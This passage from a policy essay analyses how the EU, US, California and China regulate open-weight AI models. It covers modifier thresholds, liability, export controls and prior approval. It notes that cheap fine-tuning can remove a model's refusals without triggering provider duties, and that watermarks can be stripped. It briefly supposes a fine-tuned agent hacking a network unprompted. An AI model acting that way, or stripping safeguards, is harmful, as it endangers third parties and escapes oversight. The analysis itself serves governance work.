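"Critical harm" meant mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes by a model, or comparably grave harm. The bill reflected the marginal-risk argument by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere. A developer would therefore not have been responsible merely because its model repeated a chemistry textbook.

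Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of the modified version. The original developer was supposed to consider the effects of cheaper changes in advance. But the bill's definition of a fine-tuned derivative was poorly drafted. It covered copies below the computing limit only if the work cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this left out the cheapest changes, including those that remove safeguards. The legislators almost certainly meant the opposite, because elsewhere they told developers to test for such modifications.

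SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care, not to prevent all harm, though open developers could still fairly worry about paying for what strangers do with their models. A court could have compared a developer's precautions with those of its competitors. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the civil penalty could have reached 10% of the cost of the training compute, or 30% for a later violation. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, that is up to $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for a later one, plus damages. In *Guide to SB 1047*, thezvi considers transparency the main thing the bill would have added to existing law.

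As under the EU's Code of Practice, a developer would probably have had to withhold the weights of a model that was safe only because it refused dangerous requests, since fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

### When a modifier becomes a provider

Under the European Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a new provider, with a provider's duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The rough test is whether the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

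DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, by the usual formula of six operations per active parameter per token. The line for anyone who modifies it is therefore

3.3 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 = 1.1 × 10²⁴ operations.

The model has 37 billion active parameters, so a modifier would have to train it on about 5 trillion more tokens to reach the threshold. At DeepSeek's rates for chip time, this would cost about $1.8 million.

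The Commission uses a fraction because processing the same amount of new data takes more compute on a larger model. Under a single fixed limit, a developer could retrain a small model almost completely without reaching it, while a modest change to a very large model might exceed it.

Some modifiers cannot find out or estimate how much compute was used to train the original model. Their threshold for becoming a provider is then a third of 10²⁵ operations (about 3.3 × 10²⁴) if the original poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ (about 3.3 × 10²²) if it is any other general-purpose model. If DeepSeek had kept V3's size and training data secret, a modifier might have become a provider after using only 3% of the compute that the ordinary rule allows. Providers of openly licensed models don't have to keep technical documentation, so they may never publish their training compute. They could spare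 their users this uncertainty by adding a line with the figure to the model card.

A modifier who becomes a provider has to account only for the modification. The copyright policy and training summary cover the new data, and any documentation covers the changes. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new version does too, and its provider then has the much heavier duties of notifying the Commission and assessing the risks.

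### Cheap changes that escape the rule

The compute threshold is a reasonably good way to decide which modifications require training-data documentation, because a modification that uses a lot of compute usually uses a lot of data. It is a poor indicator of how dangerous a modification is. The table applies the formula to four hypothetical modifications of DeepSeek-V3.

| Modification | New training tokens | Operations | Share of the one-third line |
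|---|---|---|---|
| Train it to stop refusing requests | 100,000 | 2.2 × 10¹⁶ | 0.000002% |
| Teach it specialised material on biological threats | 300 million | 6.7 × 10¹⁹ | 0.006% |
| Improve its command of a minority language | 50 billion | 1.1 × 10²² | 1% |
| Retrain it extensively for general use | 5 trillion | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 101% |

Only the last modifier would become a provider. The harmless language project uses 500,000 times as much compute as removing the model's refusals, so the Commission cannot solve the problem by choosing a smaller fraction. A threshold low enough to cover people who remove safeguards would also cover almost everyone who fine-tunes a model at home.

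Cheap changes can make a model more capable as well as weaken its safeguards. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, Cambridge University Press, 2025) discusses research by Davidson and others on improvements made after initial training, including fine-tuning and giving a model better tools. Most of the improvements raised benchmark scores by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% of the original training. For V3, a gain equivalent to five times the training compute would be like starting with about 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk. The modifier might use only 3% of the compute that would make it a provider. An attacker may need only one ability, so the gain could matter even though it applies to particular benchmarks and not necessarily to everything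 the model does.

The one-third figure is only "indicative", and the underlying test is whether the change is significant, so the Commission could argue that removing the safeguards from a very capable model significantly changes its systemic risk. But its FAQ says that modifiers become providers "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute, and a small developer could reasonably rely on that. Later guidance from the AI Office appears to consider more than compute, including the level of modification and who has operational control over the resulting system, according to CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

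The guidelines also imply that the original provider can be expected to think about smaller changes, because they justify the line partly on the ground that the provider cannot reasonably foresee how such a large modification will alter systemic risk. The provider of a model with systemic risk does have to consider smaller changes before release. But V3 is below the threshold for systemic risk. Neither DeepSeek nor someone who removes V3's refusals is the provider of a model with systemic risk, so nobody has a duty under Article 55 to assess the effects of removing them.

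### Regulating the people who modify models

Williams and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI compare three ways to deal with modifications to a model. A government can regulate modifiers directly, require the original developer to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and ordinary liability law.

Regulating modifiers directly would let the authorities act against the person who made the model dangerous. However, modifiers include students, hospitals and multinational companies as well as criminals. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models when the article appeared, many of them modified versions of others. Small firms would find the paperwork hardest to afford, and modifiers may not know that they have weakened a safeguard.

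Rules for the original developer apply to far fewer companies, which usually have more money and expertise. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many of these rules would be impractical for open models. A company could also evade rules that covered only the original developer by moving forbidden fine-tuning into a subsidiary. If developers were responsible for every change, they might prohibit modification, which would remove one of the main reasons for publishing weights.

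The article recommends starting with voluntary guidance and requiring original developers to take likely modifications into account. Governments should then watch whether modified models cause enough harm to justify regulating some modifiers too. It sketches a test for choosing them:

1. Is the original model already under regulation?
2. Did the modifier knowingly make a significant change to its safeguards?
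3. If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?

The rules would apply to a modifier if the answer is yes to the first question and to at least one of the others. The modifier would have to register, describe the change and its intended use, and show either that the risk is still acceptable or that it has taken measures to reduce the risk, such as running the model only in a closed environment.

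This is a better test than compute because it is based on what the modification does. It would cover someone who spends ten minutes removing the refusals from a regulated model and publishes the result, but not a team that spends months training the model in Welsh. Criminals won't register, but the duty would still give the authorities a simple offence to prosecute, and it might discourage people who remove safeguards for fun or attention and post the results under their own names.

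Legitimate users sometimes have to remove safeguards. Researchers do it to measure a model's abilities, and a security team may need a model that will analyse an attack without refusing. Requiring all of them to register would discourage useful work and produce a large register that few officials would read. A registration duty would be more proportionate if it applied only to people who distribute the altered weights or offer them as a service. People who remove safeguards on a private machine would not have to register, but a regulator is unlikely to find them anyway.

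### Tracing harm to one set of weights

Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few verifiable cases in which a modified model caused concrete harm. They suggest this may be because it is so hard to prove that the modification caused the harm. The difficulty depends on where the harm occurs.

Suppose a software firm fine-tunes an open model to summarise medical notes and compresses it to run on a clinic's computers. A doctor relies on a summary that leaves out an allergy, and the patient is injured. The clinic has the notes, the summary and the model file, so an expert can run the same notes through each version many times. Suppose the original weights omit the allergy in 2% of runs, the fine-tuned version in 3%, and the compressed version in 12%.

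The firm's changes therefore account for 10 of the 12 percentage points, and compression for most of those 10. This is good evidence about the source of the fault, but the expert cannot prove that the original model would have mentioned the allergy that day. The firm might also blame the clinic, because the doctor could have checked the notes. Even with all the evidence available, a court has to divide responsibility based on probabilities.

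Deliberate misuse usually leaves much less evidence. Investigators may have a fraudulent email or a piece of malicious code but not the computer used to make it, and dozens of models could have written it. Partnership on AI suggests that developers put "fingerprints" in their weights or watermarks in the output, but warns that determined people may be able to remove them. If a separate program adds the watermark to text, users can avoid it by not running that program.

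If the police seize a computer used in a crime, they can compare the model file on it with published weights. An unaltered copy will match exactly, and a lightly fine-tuned one will probably still be similar enough to recognise. A claimant who seeks damages from the model's developer also has to show that the model made a difference to the harm. The criminal may have been able to do the same thing with another model, or without one. When people combine several models, or train a new one on an old one's outputs, it may be impossible to attribute the harm to a single set of weights.

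### Product liability in the EU

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, Directive 2024/2853, makes such claims easier for some victims. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury and some damage to private property and data.

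The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive excludes free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside commercial activity. A university that publishes a small model purely for research is therefore probably not liable under the directive. If a company later builds that model into a product and sells it, a person injured by a defect that came from the model can sue the company but not the university.

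It is less clear whether the directive applies to a business that publishes free weights, and courts will have to decide. Under the directive, a company can supply a product commercially without charging for it. Software also counts as commercial if users provide personal data in exchange and the supplier uses that data for more than improving the software's security or compatibility. A company like DeepSeek, which gives away weights but sells access to the same models, would find it difficult to argue that the two activities are unrelated. It might argue instead that a file of weights is not a finished product, since the directive does not treat mere information, such as source code, as a product.

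If a provider does come under the directive, the disclaimer in its licence will not protect it from an injured person's claim. The MIT licence, for example, disclaims all warranties and liability, but the directive does not let a manufacturer exclude its liability to victims by contract.

The directive also treats modifiers more sensibly than the one-third rule does. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it can become liable as a manufacturer. A change can count as substantial, however much compute it used, if it makes the product more dangerous and alters its performance or purpose in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee. In the clinic example, the software firm would be the natural defendant, because it sold the product and introduced most of the fault.

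Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes proving it excessively difficult. These powers will help a patient who cannot afford to test three versions of a model. They will help victims of deliberate misuse much less, because those victims would have to persuade a court that a model was defective because a criminal was able to misuse it.

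### Fault in China

China's Supreme People's Court chose a different starting point in an opinion of 7 September 2026. Its 24 articles tell judges how to apply existing law, since China has no dedicated AI statute, according to 最高人民法院's *最高法发布《关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见》* (2026). The opinion is neither legislation nor a formal judicial interpretation, but it carries considerable authority in practice, as the lawyer Sarah Zhao explains in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes*.

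Unless a statute provides otherwise, a claimant must show that the defendant was at fault. Judges consider how autonomous and transparent the system is, what risks it poses, what the defendant did to prevent harm, and how far the parties could foresee and control the danger. Chinese courts were already moving towards this fault-based approach. In January 2026, the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed a claim over a chatbot that gave a wrong university address and then "promised" the user ¥100,000 if it was mistaken. The lawyer Ivy Liang cites that ruling as an example.

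Under the opinion, judges in cases involving open-source software should weigh the type of licence, its restrictions, the provider's safety measures and how much the provider disclosed, and can then reduce or remove the provider's liability. In particular, if someone provides code modules for AI development as free open-source software and publicly explains their functions and safety risks, judges may find that person not liable when somebody else uses the modules to cause harm.

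The drafters justify this on the grounds that people who give software away make no profit from licensing it and generally cannot control how others use it, so they owe a lower duty of care (安, 2026, *最高法明确涉AI知产纠纷案件审理规则，专家详解*). The senior judge Li Jian applied the same principle to copyright cases at the court's press conference. He wants responsibility to match both a party's ability to control the harm and its duty of care (程, 2026, *小螺号｜最高法为AI划红线，划出创新的确定性*).

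If someone notifies the provider of a hosted service that the service is generating content that violates a person's reputation or privacy, the provider must also promptly stop it or pay for the resulting harm, according to 人民法院报's *以人为本智能向善* (2026). For an open model, this duty falls on whoever runs the service.

It is unclear whether the specific exemption covers published weights. The opinion refers to "some of the code modules" needed to develop AI software, and a complete trained model is neither a module nor, in the ordinary sense, code. A judge could still reduce the provider's liability under the more general instruction. The word "may" also means that a provider that meets every condition has a good argument but no guaranteed immunity.

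Many Chinese providers may also have disclosed too little. The lawyer You Yunting checked the licences of DeepSeek-R1, GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-27B for *最高院出台新规* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. All four disclaimed responsibility, but none explained what the model was for or what risks it posed. You Yunting recommends that licences state the model's intended uses, known limitations and safety risks, and give a way to report faults. The opinion requires public disclosure but does not confine it to the licence, so a court might accept a good model card or safety report.

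This condition gives Chinese providers a reason to publish what they know about their models' faults. The European exclusion for non-commercial software doesn't, because it depends on how someone supplies the software, not on what they disclose. The usefulness of the Chinese rule depends on what judges accept. If a warning that the model "may produce harmful content" is enough, providers will add it and change nothing else. A judge who asks which dangers the provider tested for and what it found would give later providers a good reason to run the tests.

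## Prior approval and enforcement across borders

A court or regulator can enforce a duty only against someone within its reach, and most of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies. A European or American authority therefore has to pursue those companies abroad or regulate someone it can reach, such as the site that hosts the files or the company that rents out the chips. A government that has the provider within reach can act earlier through prior approval, which requires a provider to get permission before it releases a model. China and the US both moved in that direction in 2026, when China proposed to license the transfer of weights and the US briefly stopped foreigners from using two hosted models.

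### The EU's powers over providers abroad

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models through the AI Office since 2 August 2026. The same duties apply to anyone who places a model on the EU market, wherever they are based. But if a provider ignores them, its location matters a great deal.

| Power under the AI Act | What the Commission can do | How far it works against an open provider abroad |
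|---|---|---|
| Ask for information, Article 91 | Demand documents and answers | The provider has to reply, and may have no technical file if it is exempt from keeping one |
| Evaluate the model, Article 92 | Test it, or appoint independent experts to do so | Works without the provider's help once the weights are public |
| Require changes, Article 93 | Tell the provider to comply or to reduce a systemic risk | Affects the provider's own service and its next version |
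| Restrict the market, Article 93 | Tell the provider to restrict, withdraw or recall the model | The provider can take down its own pages, but other copies remain |
| Fine the provider, Article 101 | Impose up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Depends on whether the provider has money or customers in the EU |

Evaluation is the only one of the AI Office's powers that works better against providers of open models than closed ones. The Office can test a closed model only if the company hosting it grants access, but it can download an open model such as Kimi K3 and test it without asking Moonshot AI. It can also retrain the model to see how dangerous it could become. It would still need Moonshot to explain how the company trained the model and what the company's own tests found.

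Fines are harder to use. The limit is 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with turnover below €500 million can be fined up to €15 million. A fine that large would hurt a young company, but courts generally do not collect another government's fines, so the Commission has to rely on what the company stands to lose in Europe. A company that sells access to its models there could lose those customers, but one that only gives weights away has nothing there to lose, even though its model may be just as dangerous.

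An authorised representative makes a foreign provider easier to reach. The representative keeps the provider's documents and answers the AI Office's questions. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why. But the provider of an open model needs a representative only if the model has systemic risk, so the AI Office may have nobody in Europe to contact about other open models from outside the EU.

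A provider can also try to stay out of the EU. Tencent, for example, has released several of its Hunyuan models under licences that exclude the EU, Britain and South Korea. Under the Commission's guidelines, if a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product and sells it there becomes the model's provider. That company has to summarise training data it has never seen. This gives it a strong reason to choose another model, so the rule puts some pressure on developers who want European users. The rule has no effect on a person who downloads the weights for private use.

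The Commission has had its enforcement powers for only four months, and providers of older models, such as DeepSeek-R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

### China's draft export controls

The Chinese authorities can enforce rules against most of the leading open developers. On 16 October 2026, 商务部 (2026), the Ministry of Commerce, issued Announcement No. 48 together with the science ministry. The announcement proposes adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to a catalogue of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. Xinhua's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026) reports that 14 of the 40 would be prohibited and 26 restricted. The public had until 15 November to comment.

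The announcement leaves the technical thresholds to an annex, which Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026) describes item by item. A large model is restricted if it meets any one of three conditions:

1. Its developer trained it with at least 10²⁶ operations.
2. It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
3. It ranks in the world's top ten on mainstream public evaluations at the time of export.

财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) gives the same figure of 2 trillion. Other items depend on a model's training data or on what people can do with the technology. Companies could not export a model that they offered as a service and had trained on "core data", China's legal category for the data most important to national security. If they had used "important data", the next category down, they would need a licence to export a model of any size. The draft also prohibits the export of AI technology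 for generating and mutating malicious code, and restricts the export of AI technology for finding software vulnerabilities.

The first condition is the same as California's compute threshold, which even Kimi K3 probably does not reach. But K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and easily meets the second condition. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion, would need a licence only if it met one of the other two conditions.

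Total parameter count is a crude measure because a developer can reduce it without making the model much weaker. For example, the developer of a mixture-of-experts model could remove some of the experts to get down to 1.9 trillion parameters. The top-ten condition is harder to avoid but also harder to plan for, because a developer does not know its model's rank until the model is finished, and the rank can change whenever a competitor releases a model. A company that waited a few months might find that its model had dropped out of the top ten and no longer needed a licence. The ministry's spokesperson also promised, in a question-and-answer session published the same day, to remove technologies from the catalogue as they become outdated.

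### How China would treat an open release

The controls would depend on how a company takes its model abroad.

| What the company does with a restricted model | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|
| Lets people abroad use it through an API, app or website | Outside the controls |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Outside the controls |
| Publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
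| Installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Ordinary licence |
| Has already published it | Outside the controls |

The ministry grants an automatic licence almost as soon as the company applies. K3 would not need one because Moonshot has already published it, but a successor of the same size would.

This order makes little sense as a safety measure but more as industrial policy. A company that installs a model for one foreign bank would need an ordinary licence, which the ministry can refuse, but it would get a licence automatically if it published the same weights to the whole world, including the bank. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) describes the proposal as a way to limit transfers of tools that China considers vital to national security and its competition with Washington. Open releases attract developers around the world to Chinese technology,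 and the ministry says it wants to encourage such releases.

The draft includes some safety measures, such as the ban on exporting technology for malicious code. It is unclear whether that ban would apply to a general-purpose model that can write malicious code well. If it does, it could stop the release of a very capable model despite the automatic licence. A ban limited to specialised tools would have little effect on the models that most people download.

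### Registration before release

One part of the scheme is already in force. From 16 October until the revised catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they export any listed technology. This applies when they sell the technology abroad, license it for use there or come under foreign control. It also covers unfinished exports. Token Runner points out that registration is not a licence.

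MiniMax, a Chinese developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange on 23 October that it had registered the open release and overseas licensing of several recent and forthcoming models with China's Ministry of Commerce, according to 第一财经's *MINIMAX：完成若干近期已发布及预期将发布的模型的开源及海外授权使用所需的商务部技术出口登记手续* (2026). The evidence about DeepSeek is weaker and comes from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which reported that both companies had registered without difficulty. The two reports suggest that companies treat publishing weights as a kind of export, and that the ministry has so far let them go ahead.

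The questions on the registration form mainly cover who is exporting the technology, who will receive it, the destination country, the intended use and the expected price. These questions suit a sale to one customer, but an open release has no particular recipient or destination, and its price is zero. The announcement's list of questions does not include what the model can do or how its developer tested it. Registration therefore gives the government useful advance notice of a release, but not the information it would need to judge whether the release is safe.

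A register can quite easily become a system of control, because the companies already report to the ministry and the officials already know which models are coming. The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concludes that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, though it is not doing so. Two months before the draft, Webster (2026) argued similarly in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the government could always have stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights, by legal or other means, so it evidently did not consider DeepSeek V4 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk.

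Webster doubts that the Chinese government fears dissidents with open models, because it already monitors how people in China get online and what they post. The most capable models also need hardware worth millions of dollars to run at full capacity. He thinks cyberattacks on Chinese interests are a more plausible reason for the government to change its mind and clamp down on open models. The draft fits this view quite well, since the two examples of AI technology the ministry named were malicious code and the discovery of vulnerabilities.

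### The American order of June 2026

The US has controlled models in almost the opposite way. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the country. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for all customers worldwide (Khawam, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, 2026). The department later removed the controls, according to FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026).

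Lawfare describes the order as the first American export control on an AI model rather than on the chips used to train one. The order had an immediate effect because Anthropic hosts the models. But the next day Z.ai published the weights of GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence and advertised that companies anywhere could run it on their own hardware. GLM-5.2 was some months behind the best closed models in computer security, but foreign companies that wanted a model no government could switch off now had a good reason to choose an open one.

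The two countries' rules therefore barely overlap. The American order treated the use of a hosted model as an export, while China's draft expressly does not. China's draft treats publishing weights as an export that needs a licence, but American export rules generally don't apply to published technology and software that anyone can obtain.

The administration issued Executive Order 14409, on AI innovation and security, in June 2026. By mid-October it had a framework for AI models but had not published it, which makes its wider policy hard to assess. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, describes the framework as de facto licensing and says the public does not know, among other things, which models it covers, who can see it, or whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

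This secrecy is a particular problem for open providers because they cannot undo a release if they learn afterward that the model needed clearance, whereas a closed developer can suspend its service, as Anthropic did. An open provider that doesn't know whether the framework covers its model has to ask officials privately or take the risk. Asking will be much easier for large companies with offices in Washington than for a university.

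### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals would replace some of this uncertainty with a statute, though none was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, provide for evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws. The last column of the table shows what the main features would probably mean for published weights.

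| Proposal | Main features | Probable effect on published weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, Representative Lori Trahan | A power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | The regulator could prevent harm only if it learned of the danger before release |
| MONITOR Act, Senator Adam Schiff | Approval before a company releases an advanced model | The provider would have to keep the weights private until it had approval |
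| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Government evaluators inside AI companies; liability for a model's unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Evaluators could test the weights before release; liability might extend to copies that the provider cannot shut down |

A power to block models is much less useful for open weights if the regulator can use it only after release. Under the FRONTIER Act, the timing of evaluations therefore matters more than the strength of the power. The MONITOR Act avoids this problem by requiring prior approval, but it gives the regulator more work and makes every provider of an advanced model wait.

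The SAFE AI Act's liability rule could be the hardest on open providers. Suppose someone fine-tunes an open model to work as an autonomous agent, and it breaks into another company's network without being told to. The original developer did not choose the tools, the task or the new training, so the rule would be fairer if anyone who significantly modifies a model took over liability for the modification's effects.

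Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would also take effect only after 18 months. In July, AISI found that open models were four to seven months behind closed ones in computer security. If that gap persists, the public will be able to download the equivalent of today's best closed models long before the measures take effect.

None of these proposals would stop a company in Hangzhou, China, from uploading its weights. An American regulator could refuse approval, but the refusal would have no effect unless the regulator had some power over American hosting sites, cloud companies or users.

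### What export controls can still reach

An export control on published weights is close to useless because the files are already available abroad. Governments seem to accept this. China's draft excludes technology that is already public. The Biden administration's AI export framework of January 2025, which the Trump administration later rescinded, controlled the weights of some closed models but not published ones. It also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight model, so each stronger open release would have reduced what the rule covered.

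A government can still require a licence before weights are first published, as China proposes. It can restrict chips, which limits how many large models a rival can train and how many copies it can run. It can also stop its companies from giving foreign customers technical help or handing over training code and unpublished versions. Khawam concludes that export controls can still work after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

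*Just Security*, an American law and policy journal, has published two articles sceptical of controls. Its article on open models argues that controls on them would destroy open access by forcing developers to check who their users are. It says controls would also slow innovation at home and do little about misuse by people already in the country, and it recommends judging models one by one. The journal's article on technological power accepts that controls may gain time and still work for equipment such as chip-making machines. But it questions whether they can determine who leads in AI when developers on every continent share and adapt published models.

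The argument about domestic misuse is especially strong. Export controls are designed to keep technology from foreigners, so they do not stop a criminal in Ohio from downloading an American model, although the danger to the public is the same. If the concern is misuse by anyone, a safety rule for all releases is a better tool than an export licence.

### Hosting sites and cloud companies

When regulators can't reach a provider, their next option is the site that distributes its files. Hugging Face is an American company with a large presence in France, so both the US and the EU can give it orders. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets national authorities order online services to act against illegal content. The law's definition of illegal content is broad and includes information connected with an unlawful product. An authority might argue that this covers the weights of a model whose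 provider ignores the AI Act, but a court might not agree.

Removal from the main site would mainly stop casual users, since Alibaba runs its own hosting site, ModelScope, and anyone can share the files directly. It would also hinder researchers who rely on the site's version history and discussions, or who want to show that a model is dangerous. Hosts should therefore have to remove a model only when an authority identifies it and gives reasons. If hosts had to judge the danger themselves, they would probably remove too much, because they earn little from any one model and could face a large penalty for keeping the wrong one.

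Cloud companies are a better point of control for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. If a user compresses each one to 4 bits, or half a byte, the model takes up

2.8 × 10¹² × 0.5 = 1.4 × 10¹² bytes, or 1,400 gigabytes.

The user needs at least 18 data-centre chips, each with 80 gigabytes of memory, just to load the model, and more to run it well. Most people would have to rent them. A model with 7 billion weights, compressed in the same way, takes up 3.5 gigabytes and fits on an ordinary laptop.

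A government could require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent that much hardware, and to keep records for the police. This would be a fairly light duty, since large customers already sign contracts and pay bills. The 2025 American framework went further and also tried to close gaps in access to cloud computing, according to CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework*. But governments would need to cooperate, because a customer who fails the check in one country can rent chips in another.

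A cloud company that offers K3 as a ready-made service can filter requests because they pass through its own software. A company that only rents out chips may not know which model a customer is running, and would have to inspect the customer's private work to find out. Hospitals and banks choose rented chips partly to avoid such inspection. A proportionate rule would require monitoring from companies that offer the model as a service, and only identity checks from companies that rent out chips.

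These controls will also weaken as models become more efficient. A capability that needs 18 data-centre chips today may need only a desktop computer in a few years. Rules for cloud companies can delay misuse of the largest models, but they are a poor reason to release a model that would be too dangerous without them.

### Whether publishing weights is protected speech

In the US, any rule that requires approval before publication also has to survive a free speech challenge under the First Amendment. American courts are particularly suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that make people get permission before they speak.

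The closest precedent is the dispute over American encryption export rules in the 1990s, which treated posting encryption source code on the internet as an export that needed a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician who wanted to publish his program, sued the government, and a federal appeals court ruled in his favour in 1999. It reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the rules gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little judicial protection. The court withdrew the decision when it agreed to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so *Bernstein* is influential but not binding. In 2000, another appeals court also held in *Junger v. Daley* that source code is protected speech, but accepted that national security can outweigh that protection.

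Supporters of open weights can argue that the same reasoning applies to releasing model weights. A developer publishes a file, and researchers study it and build on what they find. If releases required prior approval, the government would be deciding in advance which files people may share.

The comparison between weights and source code is weaker than it looks, because a programmer can read source code and understand the idea behind it, but nobody can read 2.8 trillion numbers that way. Researchers learn from weights mostly by running experiments on them. Weights more closely resemble object code, the version of a program that machines run and people rarely read, and the judges in *Bernstein* gave no opinion on object code. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs. The court accepted that the program was partly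 speech but found that the order targeted what the program did.

A court might therefore treat weights as partly protected, and allow a rule that addresses what a model can do and restricts no more than necessary. It would probably be less tolerant of a rule aimed at the opinions a model expresses. Procedure would also matter, because in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and prove that the ban was justified. A licensing system for weights would have a reasonable chance of surviving a challenge if it had published criteria, a short deadline and a fast appeal, but an unpublished framework with no deadline would be much harder to defend.

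A rule barring American sites from hosting Chinese models would affect the First Amendment rights of those sites and of the people who want to download the weights, although a Chinese company publishing from China has no such rights. In January 2025, the Supreme Court upheld a law that barred app stores and hosting companies from distributing TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it. The Court relied mainly on the risk that China would obtain Americans' personal data. An open model running on an American's own computer need not send any data to its developer, so the government would have to justify a ban on hosting it in another way, for instance with test results showing that the model helps people make weapons.

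### When prior approval is worth its cost

Prior approval is the heaviest duty short of a ban, so it needs a clearer justification than a testing duty does on the three questions of proportionality.

Prior approval achieves its aim only where the authority can stop the release. Suppose an American regulator blocks an open model that is very good at hacking, and a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one five months later. The five-month delay may still be valuable, because software companies could use it to find and fix many of the faults that the model would have exposed. The same delay would help much less in biology, where a lasting benefit would require China to block such models too.

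A waiting period, which competition authorities already use for large mergers, is a lighter duty that might work as well as full prior approval. The provider sends its full test results to the authority and can publish after, say, 20 working days if the authority has not objected. If the authority misses that deadline, the release goes ahead instead of being held up as it would be under full prior approval, so understaffing does not become an unofficial ban. However, a dangerous model could be released because nobody had time to read the results.

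The waiting period seems better for most models above a compute threshold, since few of them are likely to be dangerous enough to block. Full approval is easier to justify when the provider's own tests show that the model is near or past a limit for mass-casualty weapons. In that case, a mistaken release could do far more harm than a few months' delay.

Neither system would need an enormous staff. Testing one model for the EU Code's four compulsory risks takes roughly 320 working days. Testing 30 models a year would therefore take 9,600 days, or about 44 full-time testers each working 220 days a year. Finding 44 people with the right skills would be harder than paying them. Providers would still lose some time, and approval might favour large companies that know the officials. An authority could reduce that advantage by publishing its decisions, with dangerous details removed.

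A flat ban on publishing the weights of models trained with more than a certain amount of compute would be simpler to run, but it would stop harmless models along with dangerous ones. The country that imposed it would still face foreign models with the same abilities, and its own researchers and companies would have to use those or go without. The ban could also extend to possession, which would make downloading a Chinese model an offence. To enforce this, the police would have to search private computers, a severe measure against people who mostly use the model to write software or translate documents. A ban on possession could be proportionate only for a particular model with proven and extreme dangers.

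### Countries that rely on other people's models

Most countries have no company that can train a leading model, so rules made in Washington and Beijing largely determine what they can use. The Straits Times warns that Chinese export controls could do even more damage to start-ups and research institutions abroad than to the Chinese AI industry. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026), there is little sign that ordinary users will lose access for now, but companies that want to license a model or install it overseas may face new requirements.

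Published weights offer some protection against this. When Anthropic switched off Mythos 5 and Fable 5 in June, its foreign customers immediately lost access. Two days after the order, the city government of Rio de Janeiro published a model built on Alibaba's open Qwen. If China stopped all open releases, Rio could keep running and training its model. But it would not get Alibaba's later versions and corrections, so its model would gradually fall behind.

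China also offers its partners easier terms. The ministry promises more help with exports for joint projects and technology sharing among members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. A country outside that group could still download whatever Chinese companies publish, but might find it harder to get a restricted model installed on its own servers with the developer's help. Access to the best open models could therefore depend partly on a country's relations with China.

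These countries also bear some of the risk of a careless release, without any say in it. A hospital in Brazil can suffer a cyberattack that uses a Chinese or American model. For such a country, a foreign approval system is useful mainly if the authority publishes what it tested and found, because local officials can then warn hospitals and banks about new kinds of attack. China's registration form does not require those results, and the American framework is not public. A government with a few skilled testers can fill part of the gap by testing published weights itself, whereas it would need the developer to give it access to a closed model.

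## What a minimal set of duties could contain

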